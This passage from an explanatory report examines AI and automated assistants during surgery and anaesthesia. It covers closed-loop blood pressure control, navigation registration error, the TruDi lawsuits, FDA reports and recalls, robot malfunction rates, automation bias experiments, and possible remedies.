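The device cuts the dose by almost half even though her pressure is still below target. The negative derivative term slows the drug because her pressure is rising fast and might overshoot the target. The integral term keeps some drug running once her pressure reaches 75 and the other two terms drop to zero. Without that term, the pump would stop at the target and her pressure would fall again.

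If the constants that set how strongly the device adjusts the dose are too high, the patient's blood pressure swings above and below the target, because each dose takes time to act. If they are too low, the patient stays hypotensive for longer. The device also needs safe limits on the dose and a fallback for when it loses the pressure signal.

### Trials of closed-loop control

Closed-loop vasopressor systems control blood pressure better than clinicians do by hand. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a meta-analysis from July 2026, pooled five randomised trials with 176 patients. Automatic control increased the share of time within the target range by 34 percentage points and reduced the share spent in hypotension by 18 points. The effect size varied considerably between trials. Time with excessively high pressure also seemed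 to fall, but that result was not statistically significant.

*Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* describes two of the randomised trials in this field. Rinehart and colleagues studied 40 intensive care patients for two hours after heart surgery. Patients were hypotensive for 1.4% of the time (about 2 minutes) with automatic control and 12.5% (about 15 minutes) with standard care. Joosten and colleagues studied 38 patients having abdominal or orthopaedic surgery, and automatic control again reduced the time blood pressure spent below target. A separate system advised on fluid in that trial, so only part of the treatment was automatic.

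The results are convincing evidence that automatic control keeps blood pressure steadier, since a machine can adjust a pump every few seconds while an anaesthetist has other work to do. They are much weaker evidence that patients recover better. If 7% of patients would normally have a kidney injury and automatic control halved that rate, a trial would need about 630 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The five pooled trials had 176 patients in total. The disappointing trials of the prediction index are also a reason not to assume that steadier pressure means fewer complications.

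There is less evidence for automatic fluid control. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* cites a scoping review that identified ten such systems at different stages of development. In a case-control study of high-risk liver and bile duct surgery, patients whose fluids were controlled automatically spent more of the operation in a state where extra fluid would not have helped the heart pump more blood. This is a sign that they had enough fluid, but it doesn't measure how well they recovered.

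### Emergency and bleeding patients

The main trials of pressure warnings and pressure targets did not include patients like this woman. HYPE, IMPROVE-multi and PRETREAT enrolled people having planned surgery. The 917-patient trial excluded urgent operations and keyhole gallbladder removal, so she would have been ineligible for both reasons. About 7% of its patients received a blood transfusion, but the median blood loss was only 200 mL. Joosten's and Rinehart's closed-loop trials did not test emergency surgery or uncontrolled bleeding either.

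A blood pressure warning could be less useful to her than to a patient having planned surgery. Her pressure was low before the operation began, so her anaesthetist is already watching for a further fall. If her pressure stays around 70 mmHg, the index would probably sound its alarm for much of the operation.

Automatic vasopressor control carries a more serious risk if the patient starts to bleed. As her blood pressure falls, the device gives more noradrenaline, which narrows her blood vessels and brings the pressure back towards the target of 75 mmHg. The monitor may show a normal pressure while her organs receive less and less blood. An anaesthetist adjusting the pump by hand would notice how often the dose had to be increased, but one relying on the device may not. The device should therefore show the dose as prominently as the pressure and raise an alarm when the dose keeps climbing,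 because a bleeding patient needs blood and a surgeon to stop the bleeding.

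## How assistants fail during an operation

An assistant can fail even when it works as designed. For example, an automatic pump can hide a patient's bleeding by keeping blood pressure normal. Other failures are faults, such as a wrong marking, a frozen picture or a robot that stops. Both kinds can usefully be sorted by what the surgeon and anaesthetist can see, because that largely determines how soon they can react.

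### What the team sees

| Failure | Typical causes | Visible sign | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong output | Unusual anatomy, missing data, a misaligned scan | None, because the display looks normal | Until the next step that nobody can undo |
| Late output | Slow processing, data typed in late | Markings that trail behind the camera, or an out-of-date value | Under a second for an overlay, minutes for a prompt |
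| Lost output | A blocked tracker, a loose sensor, a network outage | A blank or frozen display, or no sign at all if the assistant only gives alarms | Seconds if somebody is watching the display |
| Stopped equipment | An electrical or mechanical fault, a safety shutdown | An error message, or instruments that don't respond | Almost none needed |

The overlay might label the 78-year-old woman's common bile duct as the cystic duct, a mistake that inflammation, smoke and blood all make more likely. The surgeon may have ten minutes of dissection to question the label. If she notices the error only after cutting the duct, that can help with the repair but can't prevent the injury.

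A late prompt is harder to recognise than a lagging overlay, which a surgeon can see whenever the camera moves. If the scribe in the trauma room records a transfusion two minutes after it started, the screen may still display a prompt to give blood in the meantime, and the team leader can't tell from the prompt alone that it is out of date.

Lost output is easier to notice with some assistants than with others. A surgeon will probably notice when a coloured overlay disappears. But if a blood pressure warning system crashes, the anaesthetist hears no alarm, just as when the patient is stable. The failure is therefore silent unless the device shows that it has stopped working.

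Equipment that stops working is the clearest example of an overt failure, one that the team can see. *When seconds matter* (2026), a review of emergencies during robotic surgery, gives as examples persistent system errors, robot arm faults, and lost communication between the surgeon's console and the cart that carries the arms. The team has only as long to respond as the patient can safely wait.

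### How surgical navigation works

Surgical navigation shows the position of an instrument on a scan of the patient, much as GPS shows a car on a map. It is most useful in the head and spine, where bone holds the anatomy in place. It is also a good example of a system that can fail silently, because engineers can calculate how large an error to expect.

The map is usually a CT or MRI scan taken before the operation. It has to show several points that the surgeon can find again on the patient, such as small markers fixed to the skin or skull.

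The next step, registration, lines the scan up with the patient on the table. In the simplest method, the surgeon touches each marker with a pointer whose position the system can measure. This gives the computer two sets of points, one from the scan and one from the patient. It moves both sets so their centres coincide, then finds the rotation that brings the matching points closest together, as described in *LARK* (2026), a paper on a low-cost tracking system. The computer can then convert any position in the room into a position on the scan.

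During the operation, cameras or magnetic sensors track the instrument and a reference device attached to the patient. Many times a second, the software converts the position of the instrument's tip to the scan's coordinates and draws it on the scan.

If a hand blocks the tracking camera, the instrument may vanish from the screen, so the surgical team can see that tracking has failed. *LARK* was designed to cope with such blockages by using a filter that estimates positions from earlier measurements. This can bridge a short gap, but if the screen draws the estimate exactly like a measured position, the team could fail to notice when it is wrong.

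A registration error is silent from the start. The instrument still moves smoothly across the scan, and every position is wrong.

### How the error grows away from the markers

Target registration error (TRE), the distance between where the system shows a target and where it actually is, is the error that matters to the patient. *Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* points out that nobody can measure TRE directly except at known markers or anatomical landmarks. For example, a surgeon can check the system by touching the bridge of the nose, but not an artery behind the sinus.

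Engineers therefore estimate it. *Fiducial detection and registration for 3D IMRT QA with organ‐specific dose information*, a paper on checking radiotherapy doses, gives the standard formula, which comes from Fitzpatrick and colleagues:

TRE² ≈ (FLE² ÷ N) × [1 + ⅓ × (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

N is the number of markers, and FLE, the fiducial localisation error, is the typical error in locating one marker. Each of the three fractions refers to one principal axis of the marker layout. These axes are three lines at right angles through the layout's centre. In each fraction, d is the distance from the axis to the target, and f is the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the axis to the markers.

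Suppose four markers form a square with 60 mm sides, and the system locates each marker to within about 2 mm. The target lies 100 mm straight below the centre of the square. Two of the axes lie flat in the square, so the target is 100 mm from each of them and the markers are 30 mm from each. The third axis runs straight down through the target, so its d is zero. The formula gives:

TRE² ≈ (4 ÷ 4) × [1 + ⅓ × (100²/30² + 100²/30² + 0)] ≈ 8.4 mm²

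The expected error is the square root, about 2.9 mm. The next table repeats the calculation for other depths and for a wider square.

| Depth of the target below the markers | Expected error, 60 mm square | Expected error, 100 mm square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 50 mm | 1.7 mm | 1.3 mm |
| 100 mm | 2.9 mm | 1.9 mm |

The error grows with depth because small mistakes in locating the markers tilt the whole map slightly, which moves distant points more than near ones. Spacing the markers further apart reduces the tilt.

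The system can display a different figure, the fiducial registration error (FRE), which measures how closely the two sets of markers fit. For four markers with a 2 mm localisation error, the expected FRE is 1.4 mm throughout the table. *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*, a review, says this is the only accuracy measure available during registration and warns that it may mislead surgeons because it ignores the distance between the markers and the target. A surgeon who reads "1.4 mm" in this example could be working with an expected error twice as large.

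The 2.9 mm figure is only a typical value, and it can be too low. The simplest form of the calculation assumes that marker errors are random and equally likely in every direction, and it doesn't account for someone knocking the reference device after registration. A knock that tilted the map by 2 degrees would shift a point 100 mm away by about 3.5 mm.

Systems that match a scan to a flat X-ray image can also misjudge depth, because a target can be too near or too far along the line of the X-ray beam and still appear in almost the right place on the image. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (2026) cites one method that matched the image to within 1 mm on average but had a real error of over 11 mm in three dimensions.

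### The TruDi reports

The best-known allegations about AI and navigation involve TruDi, a system for sinus surgery. The main account is a Reuters investigation from February 2026, available in full in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The two lawsuits concern operations for chronic sinusitis, not emergency surgery.

TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. Until then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

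The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. In one report, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose, and in another a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

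Both of those patients are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening, in Fort Worth in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, that he injured a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and that the resulting clot caused her stroke. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not see those records, which are under a court order.

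Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon in May 2023. She alleges that her carotid artery "blew" and that she had a stroke that day. Her suit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the device "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave the warning. Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

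Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says in court filings that it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" linking the navigation system or its AI to any alleged injury. Both cases were ongoing in February 2026, and there seems to have been no public ruling or settlement by early October.

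It is unclear whether the AI had any part in locating the instruments. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Navigation systems without AI also have to align the scan with the patient and track the instrument, and an error in either step could make the instrument appear in the wrong place on the screen. The software update may have caused such an error, or a wrong anatomical label may have misled a surgeon even though the instrument's position was right. The public reports don't show which explanation is correct.

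### Why the reports don't give a failure rate

Reuters did not report how often surgeons used TruDi, so the increase from 8 reports to at least 100 does not establish that the system failed more often per operation. Reports averaged roughly 3 a year before the change and 25 a year after it. If surgeons used the system about nine times as often after 2021, an unchanged failure rate could produce the same increase.

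The number of failures is also uncertain. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame on their own, and it sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Other failures go unreported because staff may not recognise a silent error, or may attribute a resulting injury to difficult anatomy. Publicity can raise the count by prompting people to report events they otherwise would not have reported.

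Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices. At least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern a cable, a battery or a complication that would have happened anyway, but if the person filing the report saw only the injury, they might not have known that the software was wrong.

Even when a report blames a failure on the AI, the manufacturer may dispute it. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one of these events, but the company has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

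The TruDi reports are a good reason to investigate the system, especially because so many describe the same kind of error, but they don't show that AI made it more dangerous.

### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is somewhat stronger evidence of a fault, because the maker has identified a problem that needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall database and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance.

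The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and one device can be recalled several times. By the study's estimate, 96.6% of devices went a full year without a recall. Reuters described the 43% figure as about twice the recall rate of comparable devices, which could mislead. In the study, recalls of AI devices tended to come early, which suggests that testing before sale missed some problems that soon appeared in use.

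Lee and colleagues also grouped the recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 were for delayed or lost function. The first group roughly corresponds to wrong output and the second to late or missing output, so wrong output seems to be the more common reason for a recall. It may account for an even larger share of all failures, since a wrong answer is harder to notice than a missing one and so may be less likely to lead to a recall.

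A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covered 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. Half of those recalls came within 458 days. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of stand-alone software. Some recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have more to do with the hardware than with the AI.

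The two studies differ on how much clinical testing reduces the risk of a recall. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. In the newer study, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap was much smaller after adjustment for other device features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Untested devices probably do carry more risk, but 43 recalled devices are too few to measure how much more. Three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, so neither study provides much evidence about software that guides an operation.

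### How often surgical robots malfunction

Surgical robots have a longer record than AI assistants, and researchers have better estimates of how many operations use them. Most of the data concern the da Vinci robot, which surgeons control directly. When it fails, the surgeon may be able to restart it. Otherwise the team has to switch to ordinary keyhole or open surgery. The studies in the table count both as conversions.

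*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analyses 14 years of FDA reports and compares them with figures published by hospitals. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) covers the following decade of FDA reports. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pools 25 studies. *AUA 2025* (Pham, 2025) reports a conference talk based on the manufacturer's database. *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery* (Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues, 2026) covers the smallest series, from one Japanese hospital.

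| Source | Operations | Malfunctions | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues, FDA reports 2000–2013 | 1.7 million | 0.46% | about 0.04% |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues, average of hospital series | not given | 3% | 0.9% |
| Hsieh and Huang, FDA reports 2015–2025 | 15.9 million | 0.42% (all reports) | 0.02% |
| Paciotti and colleagues, pooled studies | 3.3 million | 1.0% | 0.09% |
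| Pham, manufacturer's data for 2022 | 1.8 million | 2.45% (at least one system alert) | 0.05% |
| Kizaki and colleagues, one hospital | 678 | 7.8% | 0.15% (one case) |

The malfunction rates vary so much partly because the studies count different things. At the Japanese hospital, 47 of the 53 malfunctions involved instruments, and staff found 29 of those only after the operation, when they saw frayed cables that had not affected the surgery. The rates also vary because malfunctions are under-reported. Hospitals in the older series published malfunction rates about six times as high as the FDA reports implied, which is another reason to distrust rates based on such reports alone.

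Conversions are harder to overlook, so the figures for them are probably more useful. They occurred in about 5 to 9 of every 10,000 operations in the pooled studies and the manufacturer's data. The much higher average in the older hospital series may be due to earlier machines and less experienced teams.

Most of these faults are mechanical or electrical and have nothing to do with AI. The most common specific problem in the older FDA reports was a broken or burnt piece of an instrument falling into the patient (1,557 of 10,624 reports), followed by sparks or damage to the insulating cover of an instrument's tip (1,111). In another 1,078 reports, instruments moved without a command, failed to work or were not recognised by the robot.

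System errors and video faults are rarer than broken instruments, but they are the faults that most often end a robotic operation. A conversion was mentioned in 62% of the 536 reports of system errors and 53% of the 275 reports of lost or blurred video, compared with only 2% of the reports of broken pieces. A surgeon can usually replace a broken instrument, but can't continue with the robot without a picture or working controls.

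Kizaki and colleagues describe a robot failure during a planned removal of the uterus. The surgeon was checking for bleeding when the robot shut down with one of its instruments still gripping tissue. Attempts to restart it failed, and 26 minutes passed before the team was operating by ordinary keyhole surgery. The patient remained stable and recovered without complications, but such a delay could be fatal for a patient who was bleeding heavily. An inspection later traced the shutdown to a communication error inside the console.

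Robots that rely on navigation can also give wrong output. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* sorted 140 reports about systems for joint replacement, which is mostly planned surgery. Output problems were the largest specific category for two systems, ROSA (20% of reports) and NAVIO/Cori (27%). Across the four systems with enough reports to compare, 10 reports concerned calibration and 7 concerned a software or computer failure.

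None of these rates measures how often an AI assistant fails. An assistant built into a robot, such as the ScoPilot camera control, stops when the robot stops. It can also fail by producing wrong outputs, which would appear in the FDA's figures only if somebody in the operating room recognised and reported them.

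## Why clinicians follow wrong advice

A wrong label on the common bile duct injures the 78-year-old woman only if her surgeon believes it and cuts. In experiments, clinicians often miss such mistakes or go along with them, although the usual reassurance about AI assistants is that the clinician stays in charge and will catch them.

### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias is an error of judgement with two forms. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls them commission and omission errors. A surgeon makes a commission error if they notice that the structure marked as the cystic duct looks too wide but clip it anyway because of the label. An anaesthetist makes an omission error if they see the blood pressure drifting down but wait because no alarm has sounded.

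Automation complacency is a lapse of attention in which a clinician checks the system less closely because it has usually been right. A complacent surgeon wouldn't notice the width of the duct because she would be looking at the coloured label instead of the tissue under it. Complacency does no harm while the system is right, so it can grow for years before anyone notices.

O'Keeffe (2026), in *The digital scalpel*, cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the view that automation bias and complacency both come from trust, which weakens people's ability to detect a system's errors. O'Keeffe also uses "complacency" for the gradual loss of manual skill, but that loss is better treated as a separate problem, because a surgeon can stop checking an AI overlay within weeks, long before her own skill has faded.

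The remedy depends on why the surgeon followed the wrong advice. A reminder to look at the duct again could help if she had stopped looking, but it would do little if she had already seen that the duct was too wide and deferred to the software.

### Workload, time pressure and a good track record

Heavy workload mainly increases complacency. Checking an output takes attention, and an anaesthetist who is giving fluids, ordering blood and talking to the surgeon has little to spare. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, complacency appears when other tasks compete with watching the automation. Heavy workload can also increase automation bias, because disagreeing with the system takes work, such as reopening the CT scan or phoning a colleague.

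Time pressure seems more likely to increase bias. A white paper from an American surgical society, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, points out that surgeons use mental shortcuts to decide quickly, and deferring to a machine is an easy one. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* adds that precise-looking numbers make the bias worse. A risk of 12.37% looks more certain than "about one in eight", even if the data support only the rougher figure.

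The experimental evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, and made some of the estimates under time pressure. The rate of automation bias, meaning correct first judgements that the experts abandoned after wrong advice, was 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Pathologists at a screen are under less pressure than a surgeon whose patient is bleeding, so the result doesn't rule out a stronger effect in theatre.

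A good track record strengthens both mechanisms, and to some extent this is reasonable, because a system that is rarely wrong needs less checking. But a surgeon's own experience makes an overlay look safer than it is. If the overlay mislabels a duct and nobody notices, she remembers the operation as a success. Her experience also comes mostly from routine gallbladder removals, where the overlay performs best. Even 300 operations without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of 1 in 100.

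### Wrong advice on mammograms and in written cases

A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, showed that wrong advice can strongly influence experts. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms from planned breast imaging for suspicion of cancer. The "AI" was simulated, and the researchers chose its suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the system a good track record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

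Inexperienced radiologists grading mammograms chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced radiologists, from 82% to about 45%.

Comparing how clinicians perform with right and wrong advice can exaggerate the harm done by wrong advice, because cases that are difficult for the software are often difficult for clinicians too, and some would have made the same mistake unaided. In the randomised study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors saw the AI's diagnoses in some consultations, while in others the software ran in the background. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they couldn't. Seeing the advice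 may therefore explain only about 16 of the 57 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

Language models raise the same problem, and their wrong advice is more persuasive because they give reasons for it. Sánchez reports that in a randomised trial from 2025, a language model's wrong advice misled doctors who were using it to make diagnoses, even though they had completed training in AI literacy. Such training is therefore not enough to stop doctors from being misled, but the trial can't show whether it helps, because all the doctors had it.

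*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, a 2026 preprint by Hudes that has not yet been peer reviewed, tested deliberately wrong advice on 225 physicians, who worked through written cases of critical brain conditions. They made a harmful decision in 49.4% of the cases where the advice steered them towards one, compared with 2.0% when it did not. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. Ordinary software errors may be easier to spot than advice designed to mislead, but the result is a reason not to assume that doctors will notice when advice is wrong.

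The closest evidence from surgery is a study by Leon and colleagues, which Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, median scores ranged from 0.521 for Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B to 0.896 for OpenAI's o1. The models scored 0.920 for understanding the scenario but 0.507 for patient safety. This combination is dangerous because an answer that shows a good grasp of the case encourages clinicians to trust its recommendation.

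The surgeons then saw expert reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so their first ratings had more often been too generous than too harsh. The study attributes this to surgeons accepting plausible but incorrect reasoning. Some of the changes may instead reflect deference to the experts, since a reference answer is also advice.

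Both named models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The finding that surgeons judged the models generously is less likely to be out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes but write more convincingly, so the remaining mistakes could be harder to catch.

### Surgeons and wrong incision overlays

*The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Morais and colleagues asked 19 surgeons to judge suggested incision sites overlaid on 20 still frames of robotic operations. The overlays were mock-ups, and some were deliberately wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

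The gap of only 16 points between those two percentages is more worrying than the 60.6% itself, because it would be wider if surgeons were good at telling right overlays from wrong ones. Their responses were correct 65.4% of the time overall. The published percentages imply that about 160 overlays, or about 69%, were correct. A surgeon who accepted every overlay without looking would therefore have scored about 69%, slightly better than these surgeons did using their judgement.

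The experiment was small. By a rough calculation, the true acceptance rate for wrong overlays could be anywhere from 49% to 72%, and the range is probably wider because each surgeon made several of the decisions. Using still frames also removed some of the best ways to check an overlay. In theatre, a surgeon can move the camera, pull on the tissue or wait for the smoke to clear. On the other hand, the participants had no patient to look after, which may have left them more attention for checking the overlays.

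The 60.6% from Morais and colleagues isn't comparable with the 7% from the pathology study. The first figure counts every wrong overlay that a surgeon accepted, including those she might have agreed with anyway, while the second counts only correct judgements that the advice reversed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

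An overlay that colours the anatomy may also do harm without giving wrong advice. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomised surgeons to watch videos of real injuries with or without such an overlay. In one video, surgeons with a Japanese certificate in keyhole surgery recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with the overlay and 84.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Surgeons without the certificate did better with the overlay. The colours could plausibly have disrupted the certified surgeons' search pattern, which already worked well.

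### How accurate an assistant has to be

We can use the acceptance rates from Morais and colleagues to estimate when a surgeon does better with an assistant than alone. Let *a* be the share of suggestions that are correct, *s* the surgeon's accuracy when she decides for herself, *C* the share of correct suggestions she accepts (0.769), and *W* the share of wrong suggestions she accepts (0.606).

The assistant prevents a mistake when it is right, she accepts its suggestion and she would otherwise have been wrong. This happens in a share *a* × *C* × (1 − *s*) of decisions. It causes a mistake when it is wrong, she accepts and she would otherwise have been right, which happens in a share (1 − *a*) × *W* × *s*. The two balance when:

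a ÷ (1 − a) = (W × s) ÷ [C × (1 − s)]

For a surgeon who is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is (0.606 × 0.8) ÷ (0.769 × 0.2), or 3.15. The break-even value of *a* is 3.15 ÷ 4.15, or about 76%. In 1,000 decisions, an assistant with that accuracy would prevent about 117 mistakes and cause about 116, and a less accurate assistant would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

| Surgeon's accuracy alone | Accuracy the assistant needs to break even |
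|---|---|
| 63% | 57% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 95% | 94% |

The assistant has to be almost as accurate as the surgeon. Her ability to filter out bad advice lowers the accuracy the assistant needs by only a few percentage points. If she accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, the two figures in each row would be identical.

The first row is close to the trainees' unaided score in the Keio pilot. Sonoda and colleagues note that less experienced surgeons often remove gallbladders in emergencies, so even a mediocre overlay might raise their average accuracy. But the overlay's accuracy in an inflamed gallbladder matters more than its published figure, and is likely to be lower. Trainees may also accept more of the wrong overlays than the surgeons in the experiment did.

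The formula assumes that the surgeon's own judgement is right 80% of the time, whether the assistant is right or wrong and whether she accepts or rejects its suggestion. Her accuracy does depend on whether the assistant is right if the same scarred tissue misleads both, but this has little effect on the result. If she were right 80% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the assistant was wrong, the break-even figure would rise from 76% to 77%.

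A surgeon who rejects a suggested incision site can still choose another safe one, but if she only has to decide whether a labelled structure is the cystic duct, rejecting a correct label is always a mistake. At these acceptance rates, she would be right 76.9% of the time even with a perfect assistant, compared with 80% on her own. In practice, she would probably come to trust an assistant that had always been right and accept more of its labels, which would help until it gave a wrong one.

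### When clinicians reject correct advice

Rejecting correct advice can also harm patients, but it gets less attention than automation bias. In the Morais experiment, surgeons rejected about 37 correct overlays and accepted 43 wrong ones, so the two errors were almost equally common.

As assistants improve, rejecting correct suggestions becomes a more common error than accepting wrong ones. If an assistant is right in 900 of 1,000 suggestions and the acceptance rates stay the same, the surgeon rejects 208 correct suggestions and accepts 61 wrong ones. If her own choice is also safe in 80% of those rejections, about 42 of them end in a mistake. These 42 may matter more or less than the 61, depending on the consequences. A surgeon may lose only a few minutes by ignoring a correct "safe" marking, but she may cut the bile duct if she ignores a correct warning about it.

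Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to assess knee scans from 200 cases of suspected ligament injury, with and without AI. Mean accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, which is about 9 fewer errors per 100 assessments. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that remained, or about 1.6 per 100 assessments. A hospital that withdrew this software to avoid automation bias would therefore add far more errors than it prevented.

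Doctors can also miss most of a system's benefit. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have asked it poor questions, and others may have dismissed good answers. Similarly, some trauma teams ignored useful prompts, and some surgeons discounted POTTER's accurate predictions of ventilator dependence.

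Leivaditis and colleagues argue that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a strongly validated system without good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically. The argument is sound, but strong validation is a demanding standard, and no overlay for inflamed gallbladders meets it yet. The woman's surgeon therefore has good reason to overrule the software when it conflicts with what she sees.

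### Remedies and whether they work under pressure

The most obvious remedy is to show how uncertain the system is. An overlay could draw a dashed outline around a doubtful duct or leave it unmarked. Cosma and colleagues also suggest letting surgeons hide the overlay, and that a brief prompt at a decision point may be easier to interpret than constant colouring. These recommendations are sensible, but no trial appears to have tested them during live surgery.

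Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding the outputs most likely to mislead clinicians would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. In their knee study, this would prevent about 7 errors per 1,000 assessments, without accounting for correct outputs that the filter would also withhold. The estimate is based on scans rather than operations. Neither approach helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, such as when a network gives the common bile duct a 0.99 probability of being the cystic duct and draws it with a solid line.

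AI systems can also explain their labels, for example by highlighting the part of the image that led to a label. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* asked surgeons which explanation displays they preferred, using a single still image. It acknowledges that people may be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. This is a serious problem because a satisfying explanation could make a wrong label more persuasive and so increase automation bias. *A surgical approach to building impactful artificial intelligence*, a commentary on two surgical video studies, reports that AI improved accuracy in both but that trust and transparency affected how much it helped.

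Asking clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the advice is the safeguard that has come closest to being tested under time pressure. The pathologists made their first estimates before seeing the advice, some of them under time pressure. In the DecAide trauma experiment, most clinicians also answered before the recommendation appeared, and they rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. These results are encouraging, but neither experiment randomised whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer, so they don't prove that answering first helped.

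People who answer before seeing the system's advice become attached to their answer. In the DecAide experiment, clinicians whose first answer was wrong usually kept it after seeing correct advice. Answering first may therefore reduce automation bias partly by making people ignore the system altogether.

During the woman's operation, the surgeon could name the structure she is about to clip before switching on the overlay. If the overlay showed a different structure, she would stop and look again. This check would take a few seconds at the one point where a mistake can't be undone. It would also counter complacency, because she would have to examine the tissue to name it. It wouldn't work for a blood pressure alarm, which is useful only if it interrupts.

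The third remedy is to train clinicians on the system's mistakes. Cosma and colleagues recommend showing surgeons examples of false alarms and missed structures, so they learn when not to rely on the software. This is more specific than general AI literacy, which did not protect the doctors in the 2025 trial. A surgeon who has seen an overlay colour the wrong duct in an inflamed gallbladder knows what to look for, unlike one who has only heard that AI can be wrong.

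We do not know whether such training still works under pressure. A simulation could test this by randomising surgeons to practise with or without faulty overlays, then giving all of them a time-limited operation in which only one overlay is wrong. Researchers would need to count the correct overlays that surgeons reject as well as the wrong ones they accept, because training that teaches surgeons only to distrust the software could make them perform worse. They would also need to repeat the test months later, after a long run of correct overlays had given the surgeons reason to stop checking.

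## Loss of skill after routine use

A surgeon who routinely uses an AI overlay for years might lose the ability to read the anatomy without it. If she has only stopped checking the overlay, she can start again as soon as she has a reason to, but she can't regain a lost skill by looking harder when the screen goes blank. It is far from certain that AI assistants cause this loss, and nearly all the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy.

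### Three reasons for poor work without the assistant

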